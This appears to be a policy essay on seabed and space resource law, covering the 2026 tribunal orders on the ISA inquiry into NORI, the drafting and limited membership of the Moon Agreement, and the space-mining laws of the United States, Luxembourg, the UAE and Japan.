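According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Commission asked NORI in March whether it had done, or planned to do, anything that might directly or indirectly help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention. It also asked whether NORI had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights at its own site, and whether any of this conduct included sharing exploration data with outsiders.

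NORI asked which procedure and criteria the Commission was using. The Commission's chair answered that she couldn't speak for it until it next met, which would be after NORI's replies were due. NORI and TOML took the Authority to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, in the first contentious cases the Chamber had heard. They asked the judges to suspend the inquiry, arguing that they could not respond to a case nobody had explained to them. The Authority thought the claim premature because it had only sent some questions in a private letter.

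Because of the lawsuit, NORI nearly lost its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July 2026. In late June the Chamber's president asked both sides to avoid any step that might undermine the coming orders. The Authority's lawyers interpreted this broadly and advised the Commission to stop considering NORI's request for an extension. NORI had to ask the judges to confirm that the Authority could still consider it. The Commission went ahead on 7 July, partly because letting the contract lapse would probably have started another dispute.

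The Chamber issued its orders on 18 July. In NORI's case, the judges found unanimously that the company had a plausible right to a fair procedure and that the Authority's assurances were too general to protect that right. They ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. They also told both sides not to make the dispute worse. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) points out that the judges did not stop either inquiry. They also did not decide whether NORI had broken its contract or whether mining under American law would be legal.

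In a passage that bears on the larger dispute, the judges noted that a contractor acquires "no independent legal title" to the seabed's resources, because its rights come entirely from the Convention and the contract. NORI therefore has no property to carry over into the American system. This may matter little to TMC USA, since it is asking NOAA for new rights.

On 20 July the Council extended NORI's contract for five years, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). It had little room to refuse, because the 1994 Agreement entitles a contractor to an extension if it has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but circumstances beyond its control kept it from finishing its preparations to mine. The missing rules are an obvious example, and every contractor seeking an extension has cited them. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's record of good faith should count in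 such decisions. France, Germany and several others accepted the extension but insisted that it must not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry.

Greenpeace International called the extension a reward for a company with ties to unlawful mining plans. The complaint is reasonable, but cancelling the contract as punishment would have been risky. It would have ignored the Authority's promise to the judges to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and left the company with less to lose by mining without the Authority's approval.

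The Authority's slowness is a more serious problem. Under the Council's decision of 24 July, the two contractors may have until July 2027 to answer the Commission's questions, two years after the Council ordered the inquiry and about seven months after the company expected its American permit. The judges were right to insist on a fair hearing, and most of the delay arose because the Commission meets only a couple of times a year. But if the Authority takes two years to get answers from a company, it will struggle to restrain one that can start mining sooner.

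### Is it legal for a non-party to mine?

The American argument starts from the freedom of the high seas. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the United States can't owe duties to the Authority under a Convention it never ratified. According to UNCLOS Debate's *Evidence*, Congress stated in the 1980 Act that seabed mining was a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests. The Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, takes the same position. UNCLOS Debate quotes its statement that seabed minerals, like fish, are "open to anyone to take" provided that the miner claims no sovereignty and respects other miners.

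The comparison is only partly helpful, because a fishing boat can take its catch and leave, while a seabed mine needs the same site for decades and nodules take millions of years to grow back. The Restatement also dates from 1987, before the Convention took effect and before most industrial countries joined it.

Opponents argue that the ban on unilateral mining now binds all states as customary law. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The evidence includes the 1970 declaration, which no state opposed, and the Convention's very wide membership. The Authority's members repeated in July 2026 that only the Authority could control mining in the Area. Even the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, which suggests it did not think states were free to mine there on their own.

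There are two good replies. First, the practice consists mostly of not mining, and for most of that time mining didn't pay, so it's hard to tell whether states were obeying a rule or just weren't interested. Second, international law generally exempts a state that openly and persistently objected to a custom while it was forming. The United States has a decent claim to this exemption, since it maintained even in 1970 that mining could proceed before there was a treaty.

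The case against exclusive claims is therefore stronger than the case against mining itself. Even the 1980 Act disclaims exclusive rights to the seabed. It is harder to show that the United States in particular is barred from collecting nodules without claiming exclusive rights. But this is unlikely to reassure a company much, because it needs banks to finance a mine that a rival could legally enter.

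No international court is likely to rule on the American position soon. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear cases involving the Authority, its contractors and parties to the Convention, but not a case against the United States. It could give an advisory opinion if the Authority requested one. The Authority's Assembly discussed a request in July but couldn't agree on whether to make one or what to ask. Malta is now coordinating work on possible questions for 2027.

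Members could put pressure on the company's suppliers without waiting for an opinion. TMC USA has an agreement with Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for the technology and infrastructure it needs to mine, according to Greenpeace (2026). Switzerland and the Netherlands belong to the Authority and could try to stop Allseas from taking part. Other members could bar their companies from processing or buying the nodules. An American permit may therefore not be enough while the company depends on foreign partners. Such pressure would have much less effect on a country whose own robots could build the ships and refineries.

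## The Moon Agreement and why most states stayed out

Governments applied the common heritage principle to the Moon three years before they finished the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its members to set up an international regime for mining them. It has been in force since 1984, but only 17 states belong to it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Japan have all landed spacecraft on the Moon, and none has ratified the agreement.

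### Ten years of drafting

According to Mayer's *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (2022), the United States was among the first to suggest a treaty on the Moon, in 1966. The Outer Space Treaty followed a year later but had no rules for mining, and COPUOS returned to the subject in 1969. Less than a year after the first Moon landing, Argentina submitted a draft agreement that declared the Moon and other celestial bodies the common heritage of mankind, a principle the General Assembly had not yet adopted even for the seabed.

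Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko sent his country's own draft to the UN Secretary-General in May 1971, according to Dula, an American lawyer who opposed the eventual treaty. That November the General Assembly asked COPUOS to work on a text, and it encouraged the work every year until 1978.

Delegates argued over whether the treaty should cover only the Moon or other celestial bodies as well. They found it harder to agree on the common heritage principle. A State Department official told Multinational Monitor (*Corporations Battle Moon Treaty*, 1980) that the Soviet Union's refusal to accept the principle had been the only obstacle for four years. This is an American account of a Soviet position, but it is plausible because COPUOS works by consensus, so one state could block agreement.

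Austria combined the earlier drafts into a compromise text in 1978, and COPUOS agreed on the final version the following year. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979. It took effect on 11 July 1984, thirty days after Austria became the fifth state to ratify it, following the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile and the Netherlands.

### What Article 11 provides

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) covers every celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Most of its rules on resources are in Article 11.

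Paragraph 1 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". A government could therefore accept common heritage for the Moon without accepting whatever meaning the seabed negotiators gave it. This may have made the phrase easier for the Soviet Union to accept.

Paragraph 2 of Article 11 repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. Paragraph 3 extends it by barring any state, organisation or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". For members, this settles the old dispute over whether the ban applies to companies. Building a station also gives no one ownership of the ground beneath it.

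Like the Outer Space Treaty, the Agreement has no rule on who owns material after extraction. But the natural reading of the Agreement's words "in place" is that extracted material can become property, since the drafters otherwise had no reason to add them. Paragraph 3 also lets the future regime make different arrangements, presumably including exclusive rights to a site.

Under paragraph 5, the parties "undertake to establish an international regime" for exploiting the resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime's main purposes, listed in paragraph 7, are orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits. States that don't join have no claim to a share, and the shares need not be equal. Developing countries and countries that have contributed to exploring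 the Moon are both to get special consideration, so Ghana and the United States could each have cited the provision in its own favor.

The parties must also report any resources they discover, as far as feasible and practicable. Until a regime exists, paragraph 8 requires them to handle resources in a way that is compatible with the regime's purposes and with Article 6, which deals with scientific samples.

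Article 6 lets a state collect samples, take them home and keep them for research, though it should consider sharing some. During scientific work a state may also use lunar material "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions", so a research base could make drinking water or rocket fuel from ice. Nobody defined "appropriate", and a large base might need a lot of fuel.

Article 9 is less well known but applies directly to the sunlit ridges near the poles. A station may occupy only the area it needs and must not impede free access to the rest of the Moon. Its owner must report the location at once and confirm every year that the station is still in use. These rules would strengthen the case against a country that stretched a telescope wire along a ridge to keep others away, though the country could still reply that the experiment needs the whole ridge.

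The Agreement provides for far fewer institutions and detailed rules than the seabed regime does. It creates no licensing authority, mining company or court. It sets no fees or royalties, and does not limit how much one state may extract or how many sites it may hold. It also does not specify who decides when mining is "about to become feasible".

That last gap would matter most in an industrial explosion, because the parties would begin negotiating just as the leader was preparing to mine. Governments took eight years from the Soviet proposal to agree on a text that left out the difficult parts. If extraction doubled every year, it would grow 256-fold in that time.

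### The campaign in Washington

American opposition to the Moon Agreement began with the L5 Society, a group based in Tucson, Arizona, whose members wanted to live in space. The society had about 4,000 members, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, and hoped to build a space colony out of lunar material. It took its name from a point on the Moon's orbit where gravity would help keep such a colony in place.

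The Society hired Leigh Ratiner, the lawyer who had spoken for the United States in the UN's seabed committee. He had also represented Kennecott Copper, which wanted to mine the seabed, during the Law of the Sea negotiations. Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against the treaty in September 1979, three months before the General Assembly adopted it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*).

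By January, L5 News (1980), the Society's magazine, was listing the results of the Society's lobbying. Larry Winn, the senior minority member of the House science committee, had refused to speak for the treaty at the United Nations, and the committee's chairman, Don Fuqua, had expressed "grave doubts". The most important converts were Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They had written to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in October that the resource rules could "serve as a practical moratorium on private investment" and so help the Soviet Union. With both opposed, the treaty had little chance in the Senate. In March, L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) reported that no member of Congress had publicly supported the treaty.

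The Society had good reason to exaggerate its influence, and it wasn't the only group campaigning against the treaty. United Technologies, which made jet engines, helicopters and lifts, bought newspaper advertisements across the country saying the treaty would mean "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. The Aerospace Industries Association also objected to parts of the treaty, according to the National Space Society.

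Some of the criticism was wrong. Sheffield (1980), in *AAS Against Lunar Agreement*, claimed that the treaty would restrict development beyond Earth to governments and international organisations. But Article 14 allows private organisations to operate on the Moon if their government authorises and supervises them, much as the Outer Space Treaty does. The Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space* later claimed that the treaty called for an international public enterprise to develop the Moon's resources. The Moon Agreement provides for no such body, though the Convention on the Law of the Sea created one, called the Enterprise.

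A Senate subcommittee held hearings on 29 and 31 July 1980. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, conceded at the start that the United States would not sign the agreement before 1981. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) gave the L5 Society's members all the credit, perhaps because Ratiner's office supplied the report.

Owen defended the treaty by arguing that it imposed no legal moratorium on mining, that it didn't oblige the United States to join a future regime it found unsatisfactory, and that common heritage on the Moon would have its own meaning, independent of the seabed talks. He conceded that the United States might need to attach its own interpretation when it ratified.

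Ratiner answered that a company deciding whether to invest would care less about what "common heritage" could mean than about how most countries interpreted it. He proposed that the United States refuse to sign until COPUOS had agreed on a protocol defining the phrase in a way that protected American interests. The chairman, Adlai Stevenson, asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition. Ratiner said no, but added that it would be useful for the Senate to learn that before it approved the treaty.

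Other witnesses also discussed the seabed. Marne Dubs, who represented the American Mining Congress, used the experience of ocean mining companies to argue that ratification could discourage investment in space. Richard Darman of Harvard thought a central question was how likely the lunar regime was to resemble the one then emerging for the seabed. Eilene Galloway, an expert on space law, saw no need for the two regimes to be alike. She suggested modelling the lunar regime on INMARSAT, a new international organisation that ran communications satellites for ships, and wanted an American advisory committee to begin work on the idea immediately.

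NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his attitude as "massive indifference". He thought mining the Moon was technically possible but far too expensive, and he preferred to wait to write rules until it was feasible. Negotiators who wait know more about the industry, but they also know which of their countries will lead it, and the leader then has less reason to agree to limits.

Carter lost the presidential election that November, and no president since has signed the treaty. The Soviet Union didn't sign it either. An official of the UN's outer space division had told Multinational Monitor in the spring that the Soviet Union would sign as soon as the United States did, and that another 20 or 30 countries would follow.

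The Soviet Union had spent years resisting the principle that Church and Javits thought would help it, and the State Department official found it strange "to see the treaty called by some a Soviet plot". The senators' worry still had some basis, because a treaty that frightened off private investors would do more harm to a country that relied on them than to one whose government paid for everything.

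### Does the Agreement impose a moratorium?

On the text alone, the State Department had the better case. No article prohibits mining before the regime exists. The drafters could have modeled a moratorium on the General Assembly's 1969 seabed resolution, but they didn't. Paragraph 8 of Article 11 also supports the department's reading. It requires resource activities to be compatible with the regime's purposes rather than its rules, which would be odd if no activity could begin until the rules existed.

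The other side can point to Article 6, which gives scientific missions special permission to use lunar material. The drafters would hardly have needed to include that permission if states were already free to extract what they liked. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* also describes one understanding of common heritage under which any exploitation must follow rules made by the international community as a whole. Under that understanding, exploitation would have to wait until those rules exist. But the analysis also says that the Agreement gives common heritage its own meaning, which will remain uncertain until there is a regime.

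Church and Javits were making a different point when they called the moratorium "practical". A company could spend billions on a lunar mine and only then learn what fees it had to pay, or whether it could keep the site at all. Dula feared that a later regime might appropriate such investments. This is a serious objection to any promise to write the rules later, though no company was losing money to this uncertainty in 1980. The technical witnesses at the hearings thought lunar mining was economically speculative with or without a treaty.

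Who gains from stalling depends on whether mining must wait for the regime. If it must, a party that wants no mining can hold out in the negotiations indefinitely. If mining can start first, the leading miner has an incentive to hold out, because every year without rules lets it take more. The Agreement sets no deadline that would limit either tactic. Owen's interpretation was meant to reassure senators, and it did so by leaving American companies free to start mining. That freedom is the text's main weakness for anyone worried about first-mover capture.

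### Who belongs, and why Saudi Arabia left

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed between 1980 and 1982 but never ratified.

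The other four United Nations space treaties have far more parties than the Moon Agreement. By UNOOSA's count at the start of 2025, the treaty on registering space objects had the fewest of the four, with 76, while the agreements on rescuing astronauts and on liability for damage had 100 each. In 2025 the American delegate to the COPUOS legal subcommittee spoke of "the 4 core space treaties", leaving out the Moon Agreement, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* (2025).

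Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and is the only state to have left. It gave notice on 5 January 2023, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. *Space Law of Saudi Arabia*, published in 2023, noted that the official reasons were "yet to be revealed", so explanations for the withdrawal are inferences. Finnigan (2023) suggests that the cause could be Article 11. Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon, less than six months before it gave notice. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* described the move as not entirely unexpected, given the Accords and the country's plans for a space industry.

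Other governments in the same position don't think the Accords legally require them to leave the Moon Agreement. Australia belongs to both and holds that they are consistent. Austria signed the Accords while promising to respect all five United Nations space treaties, which include the Moon Agreement. Saudi Arabia may have left to remove any doubt for partners and investors, which would fit Ratiner's argument about how companies treat an uncertain text.

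### Why it failed

The duty to share benefits probably put off some countries that expected to mine, but it can't explain why poor countries stayed out, since they stood to gain. The Convention on the Law of the Sea had a much stronger sharing scheme, and developing countries brought it into force almost by themselves. By then only nine states had joined the Moon Agreement, including three rich ones, Australia, Austria and the Netherlands.

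The link to the seabed talks explains the American decision better than it explains the decisions of other states. The same lobbyist and some of the same mining interests were involved in the debates over both treaties, and critics attacked the Moon Agreement for features that only the seabed treaty had. If this link had been the main obstacle everywhere, the 1994 revision of the seabed rules should have removed much of it. But Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain all joined the seabed treaty after the revision and have stayed out of the Moon Agreement.

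An open-ended promise mainly deters countries with something to lose. A government whose companies might mine the Moon would reasonably hesitate to commit to rules it hadn't seen, even with Owen's assurance that it could later stay out of the regime. The promise was harmless to a government without such companies, but also of little benefit to it.

Lack of interest seems the best explanation for most of the states that never joined. Nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972 or had a realistic plan to mine it. A developing country that joined the seabed regime got a vote in the Authority and could sponsor a company to mine a reserved site. Joining the Moon Agreement gave it the right to take part in a negotiation that might never happen, over resources that the two leading space powers had not committed to share. The 20 or 30 countries that were supposedly waiting for the United States had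 little reason to join first.

Indifference is a weaker explanation for staying out today, because several governments now plan bases near the lunar ice and the Moon Agreement has still gained hardly any members. Armenia was the last to join, in 2018. The Artemis Accords had 76 signatories by September 2026, according to NASA (2026). Countries that hope to take part in lunar mining seem to prefer an arrangement that doesn't commit them to a sharing regime. The sharing duty may therefore matter more now than it did in 1980, when there was nothing to share.

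### The case for keeping it

Some members still recommend the treaty. In 2008 Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Philippines submitted a joint statement on the benefits of joining, a topic that a United Nations working group had scheduled alongside its discussion of low participation. Austria has since urged other states to join because the Agreement offers "substantial benefits and guarantees" beyond those of the other four treaties.

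Parties to the Moon Agreement have to disclose more about their missions than the Outer Space Treaty requires, and they can't occupy more ground than a station needs. The agreement's vagueness alarmed investors, but it also leaves the parties free to design a regime unlike the seabed's, such as the INMARSAT model that Galloway proposed. Greece suggested in April 2026 that negotiators on space resources could draw on the seabed, radio-frequency and Antarctic regimes, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Article 11 would not prevent the parties from combining the three.

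The members could also start work on the mining regime without waiting for the great powers. Under Article 18, a third of them (currently six states) can ask the Secretary-General to call a review conference, provided that a majority (currently nine) agrees. The conference would have to consider how to set up the regime. But its rules would not bind any of the countries now planning to build at the Moon's south pole.

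## National space-mining laws since 2015

While most countries ignored the Moon Agreement, four governments passed laws that let companies own what they mine in space: the United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. All four are parties to the Outer Space Treaty and maintain that they are complying with it. Their laws claim no territory. In effect, each government promises to treat whatever its own companies mine, such as lunar ice, as those companies' property.

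### The four laws

Under the American law, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a United States citizen who recovers space resources commercially may own, transport, use and sell whatever he or she has "obtained". "Citizen" includes any company set up under American law, and foreign companies that Americans control. The law defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ", meaning a non-living one that is still in place, such as water or minerals. Ownership must therefore begin at some point during extraction, but Congress didn't specify when. An article in The Space Review argues that the law also leaves it unclear which resources a company can own. Sunlight, for example, fits the literal definition, though Congress presumably had mined materials in mind.

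The *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* directs the president to promote mining "subject to authorization and continuing supervision", as the Outer Space Treaty requires, but it doesn't name an agency to supervise it. This gap remained in August 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover. The act addresses other countries' interests only by referring to America's "international obligations". Its last section says the United States is not asserting sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Congress phrased this as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion, which makes it a slightly weaker disclaimer than the one in the 1980 seabed act.

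Luxembourg's law is more direct about ownership and much more detailed about licensing. Article 1 of the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) reads, in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned." An unofficial translation by Schirrer, in *New Luxembourg Law Opens the Door for Space Mining Missions*, has "susceptible to appropriation", which is awkwardly close to the wording of the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation by states. The law doesn't define space resources, although it excludes orbital positions and radio frequencies, and it doesn't specify when ownership begins. Read literally, it could allow ownership of ice still in the ground, but it also holds miners to Luxembourg's international obligations, which probably rules that out.

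Only companies with their registered office and central administration in Luxembourg can apply for a licence. The government based the licensing rules largely on its regulation of the financial sector, according to the notes to the *Draft law on the exploration and use of space* (2016). An applicant must therefore identify its large shareholders, show that its managers are of good repute, have its accounts audited and prove that it can cover the mission's risks. Ministers supervise the mission throughout and must withdraw a licence if the company doesn't use it within three years. Mining without a licence can lead to five years in prison.

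The UAE's 2019 space law left the terms of mining to the cabinet, as does its replacement, *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023). The current terms date from November 2025 and appear in the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025). They apply to Emirati nationals, companies with headquarters in the country and foreign companies operating there. With a permit, an operator gets property rights over resources it has "explored, exploited, or utilized". These rights probably aren't meant to cover deposits still in the ground. Although "explored" suggests that surveying a deposit might be enough, the resolution's next paragraph refers to "extracted" resources, and the whole article is subject to the country's treaty obligations.

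Of the four sets of rules, the UAE's are the most thorough on other countries' interests. Before granting a permit, the UAE Space Agency must consider other states' right to visit installations on the Moon and the UAE's duty to consult any state whose activities the mining might disrupt. Operators must report every year and describe the condition in which they leave the site. However, the 2023 decree lets the agency's chairman set up a committee to exempt any operator from needing a permit. Enforcement has barely begun. In July 2026 the agency gave space companies 90 days to obtain the permits they should already have had, according to Aletihad's *UAE Space Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026).

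Japan has the clearest rule on when ownership begins. Under its *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for Exploring and Developing Space* (Japanese Law Translation, 2021), a company owns what it has mined once it possesses the material and intends to own it, provided that it followed its approved plan. The plan must give the purpose, period, place and method of the mining. The prime minister grants the mining licence after consulting the industry minister. A company also needs the licence that Japan already required for controlling a spacecraft from facilities in Japan, so the location of those facilities matters more than the applicant's nationality.

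The Japanese government must also publish each licence holder's name and plan, partly to prevent disputes, though it can withhold details that would unfairly harm the company. The act must not "unjustly" harm other states that are exercising their freedom to use space, and it commits Japan to working for internationally consistent rules. In March 2026 the government approved a bill to extend the underlying licensing law to reusable rockets and servicing satellites in orbit (Suetomi, 2026, *Japan Shifts to Next-Generation Space Transportation Regulation With Space Activities Act Amendment*).

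| | Who may apply | What the company owns, and from when | What the state supervises | Other states' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Citizens, American companies and foreign companies they control | Any resource "obtained", with no definition of that moment | Supervision required, but no agency named | Covered only by a reference to international obligations |
| Luxembourg | Companies based in Luxembourg | "Space resources", with no starting point | The mission, and the company's owners, managers, finances and risks | Covered only by a reference to international obligations |
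| United Arab Emirates | Nationals, companies based there and foreign companies operating there | Resources "explored, exploited, or utilized" under a permit | Safety, debris, contamination, interference and the state of the site afterwards | Access and consultation considered before a permit is granted |
| Japan | Anyone controlling the spacecraft from Japanese facilities | Mined material, once the company possesses it and intends to own it | The company's ability, and its purpose, period, place and method | No unjust harm to other states, and publication of most plans |

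### What the laws leave out

None of these laws limits how much a company can take. Luxembourg's ministers may write limits into a licence, and a Japanese company owns only what it mines under its approved plan, so either government could impose a cap. But neither has to, and a government that has just passed a law to attract space miners is unlikely to be strict about how much they mine.

The laws don't require anyone to share the proceeds. Luxembourg charges between €5,000 and €500,000 per application, but the fee only covers processing. Under the 1982 seabed terms, by contrast, a miner had to pay the International Seabed Authority out of its revenue and offer it a second site.

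Also, no rule decides between two claimants at one site. Suppose a Japanese and an Emirati company both plan to mine the same crater for ice. The Emirati agency can decide who has priority, but only "at the national level", so its decision wouldn't bind the Japanese company. Japan can publish where its company plans to dig, but that doesn't keep anyone else away. Both companies' licences are valid, and each company owns whatever it extracts. If they start together and one digs four times as fast, it ends up with 80% of the ice. The Outer Space Treaty would require the two governments to show due regard for each other and to consult, but it has no rule for who should get the ice.

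A government that tried to fix this alone might lose its mining companies to other countries. ispace, a Japanese company that builds lunar landers, lists offices in Tokyo, Denver and Luxembourg, so it already has a presence in three of the four countries. Governments do compete for such companies. Luxembourg committed €100 million to support space-resource businesses, according to JD Supra's *Luxembourg sets out to become a global hub*, and reached agreements with two of the best-known asteroid-mining start-ups, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries. By January 2019 other companies had bought both start-ups before either had mined anything, so uncertainty about ownership was evidently not the only thing holding the industry back.

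### Is extraction appropriation?

Supporters of these laws point to Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from appropriating outer space and celestial bodies but doesn't mention resources. They also cite Article I, which guarantees the freedom to use space, because using a resource such as ice usually means consuming it. In December 2015 the directors of the International Institute of Space Law, a professional association, concluded that the use of space resources is permitted because the treaty doesn't clearly ban taking them.

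Supporters can also point to the Moon Agreement, which has a separate clause against owning resources "in place". That clause would hardly have been needed if Article II already covered resources. This is only suggestive, because the Agreement also repeats the Article II ban itself, so its drafters were evidently willing to restate existing rules.

Supporters can also point to past practice. American astronauts brought home 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, Soviet and Chinese probes returned smaller amounts, and each government treats its samples as its own. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three specks of Soviet moon dust for $442,500. Critics can fairly answer that nobody was likely to start a legal dispute over a few specks, and that collecting samples for science differs greatly from mining for sale.

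The critics' most fundamental objection is that no state has the authority to grant rights to lunar minerals. Ownership is a right against everyone else, so somebody must have the power to create it. A government can sell the right to mine its own land because it governs that land. No state governs the Moon, so critics argue that a state that grants mineral rights there is appropriating the Moon "by any other means".

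Supporters reply that their governments aren't granting anything. They compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish because they caught it, and their national law recognises their ownership. This argument is good for a law limited to extracted material, as Japan's is, but less convincing for one that could be read to cover a deposit before anyone has mined it.

One government's recognition of a company's ownership doesn't bind other governments. An American court would presumably protect an American company's ice from another American company, but a Russian court might hold that the company never owned it. No international court has settled the question.

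Other critics accept that a company can own the ice it mines but object to mining without limit. A company could take all the ice in a crater without ever claiming the crater, and other countries would still have legal access to the site but find no ice there. These critics point to Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids appropriation "by means of use", and Article I, which requires the use of space to benefit all countries. They argue that a treaty written to stop states from taking the Moon should not be read to let them take everything valuable on it.

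This objection is hard to apply because nothing in the treaty helps to identify the point, between the first bucketful and the whole deposit, at which extraction would become unlawful. That weakens the critics' case in court. It also means that a government that wants a limit on quantity will have to negotiate one, because it can't rely on Article II to provide it.

### The trawler and the asteroid

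Luxembourg's legislators justified ownership partly by analogy, according to the law firm Arendt & Medernach, and the analogy that supporters of space mining use most is fishing. Fishing shows that people can own something taken from a place that nobody owns, but it is a poor argument for unlimited taking. Fish breed, whereas lunar ice builds up far too slowly for any miner to wait for more. The Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires states to conserve fish stocks on the high seas, and regional organisations set catch limits for many of those stocks, so a company that wants to mine the Moon on the same terms should expect a quota.

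The fishing analogy works less well for a small asteroid. Suppose a company puts a bag around a rock 10 metres across that weighs about 1,000 tonnes, heats it to drive off the water and smelts the rest. The example is plausible, since NASA once planned to bag an asteroid of roughly this size and tow it to an orbit around the Moon, before it switched to collecting a boulder and then cancelled the mission. No one may appropriate the asteroid itself, because it is a celestial body, but the company's national law gives it ownership of all the water, metal and slag. The company would use up the whole asteroid without ever claiming it, whereas a fishing boat takes only fish and leaves the sea in place.

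The American definitions don't prevent a company from taking an entire asteroid. An "asteroid resource" is a resource found "on or within a single asteroid", and a citizen is entitled to "any" that he or she obtains. This wording distinguishes an asteroid from the resources in it, but an asteroid is made up entirely of its minerals, so a company that can use all of them is entitled to the whole asteroid. An American company might argue that it had "obtained" everything as soon as it closed a bag around the asteroid. A Japanese company would have a harder time making that argument, because it owns only what it has mined.

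Small asteroids would fall outside Article II of the Outer Space Treaty if they didn't count as celestial bodies. The treaty doesn't define the term, and some lawyers have suggested excluding anything that people can move. But an asteroid's legal status would then depend on technology, which is a problem. Better space tugs could move bigger asteroids, so the actor with the best tugs would face the fewest legal restrictions.

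A law could also allow extraction but forbid using up an entire celestial body. A company could comply with that rule and still take 99% of the body.

Another option is to accept that people will use up some asteroids. That is reasonable for 10-metre rocks, since there are probably millions of them near the Earth's orbit. It is harder to accept for the few large, accessible asteroids that are rich enough to mine, and fast growth would soon make it possible to use those up too. The asteroid Bennu is about 490 metres across and weighs around 73 million tonnes. Suppose a plant there processed 1,000 tonnes in its first year and doubled its output every year. More than half of Bennu would remain after 15 years, but it would all be gone little more than a year later. If extraction counts as appropriation only when most of the body has gone, there would be almost no time to enforce the rule.

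### Which governments object

The United States has tried to prevent a customary rule against space mining from developing. In April 2020, President Trump signed an executive order saying that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons". According to the order, uncertainty about mining rights, created partly by the Moon Agreement, had discouraged companies. The order directs the secretary of state to seek joint statements and agreements with other countries in support of mining, and to object whenever anyone treats the Moon Agreement as customary law. If a custom against mining did form, these objections would help the United States claim exemption as a persistent objector, as it could for the seabed.

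In a 2020 executive order, the United States rejected the view of space as a "global commons" that everyone should manage together. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't use that phrase, so rejecting it didn't contradict the text, and the order didn't change the treaty's ban on appropriation.

The current American position is much the same, but in grander language. The White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), a proclamation Trump issued on 3 November, calls the solar system and everything beyond it "the province of all humans" and open to American citizens for development and permanent settlement. It promises to respect America's international obligations. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that it comes with no funding or instructions. She quotes Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, as saying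 that the wording fits the Outer Space Treaty and doesn't make space a global commons in law.

The November proclamation does not claim that the Moon belongs to the United States. Two months earlier, however, Lezhneva (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that Trump had said it did, and noted that this contradicted international law. It would also contradict the 2015 act's disclaimer.

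Russia has been the most prominent opponent. After the 2020 order, a senior official at Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, accused the United States of planning to seize other planets and compared this to colonial conquest. The Kremlin's spokesman said that any attempt to privatise space would be unacceptable, but that he couldn't yet tell whether the order was such an attempt. A year earlier, Russia had offered Luxembourg an agreement on cooperation in space, and Russia's deputy prime minister had expressed interest in joining Luxembourg's space-mining efforts. Russia may therefore object less to mining than to the United States setting the terms.

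Belgium is no longer a good example of a country that opposes space mining until international rules exist. It belongs to the Moon Agreement, and in 2019 it joined Greece in proposing that COPUOS work on an international regime for space resources. But it also agreed that year to cooperate with Luxembourg on the subject, and in January 2024 it signed the Artemis Accords, whose signatories accept that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Belgium can consistently hold that mining is lawful and that there should be international rules for it.

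### Buying moon dust for a dollar

In December 2020 NASA tried to strengthen the case for private ownership of space resources by agreeing to buy lunar soil from companies. The four contracts, each for between 50 and 500 grams, were worth $25,001 in total. Lunar Outpost, in Colorado, asked for $1, Masten Space Systems, in California, asked for $15,000, and ispace's Japanese and Luxembourg companies asked for $5,000 each. The sellers had to collect the soil, photograph it, and transfer ownership to NASA, but they could leave it on the Moon.

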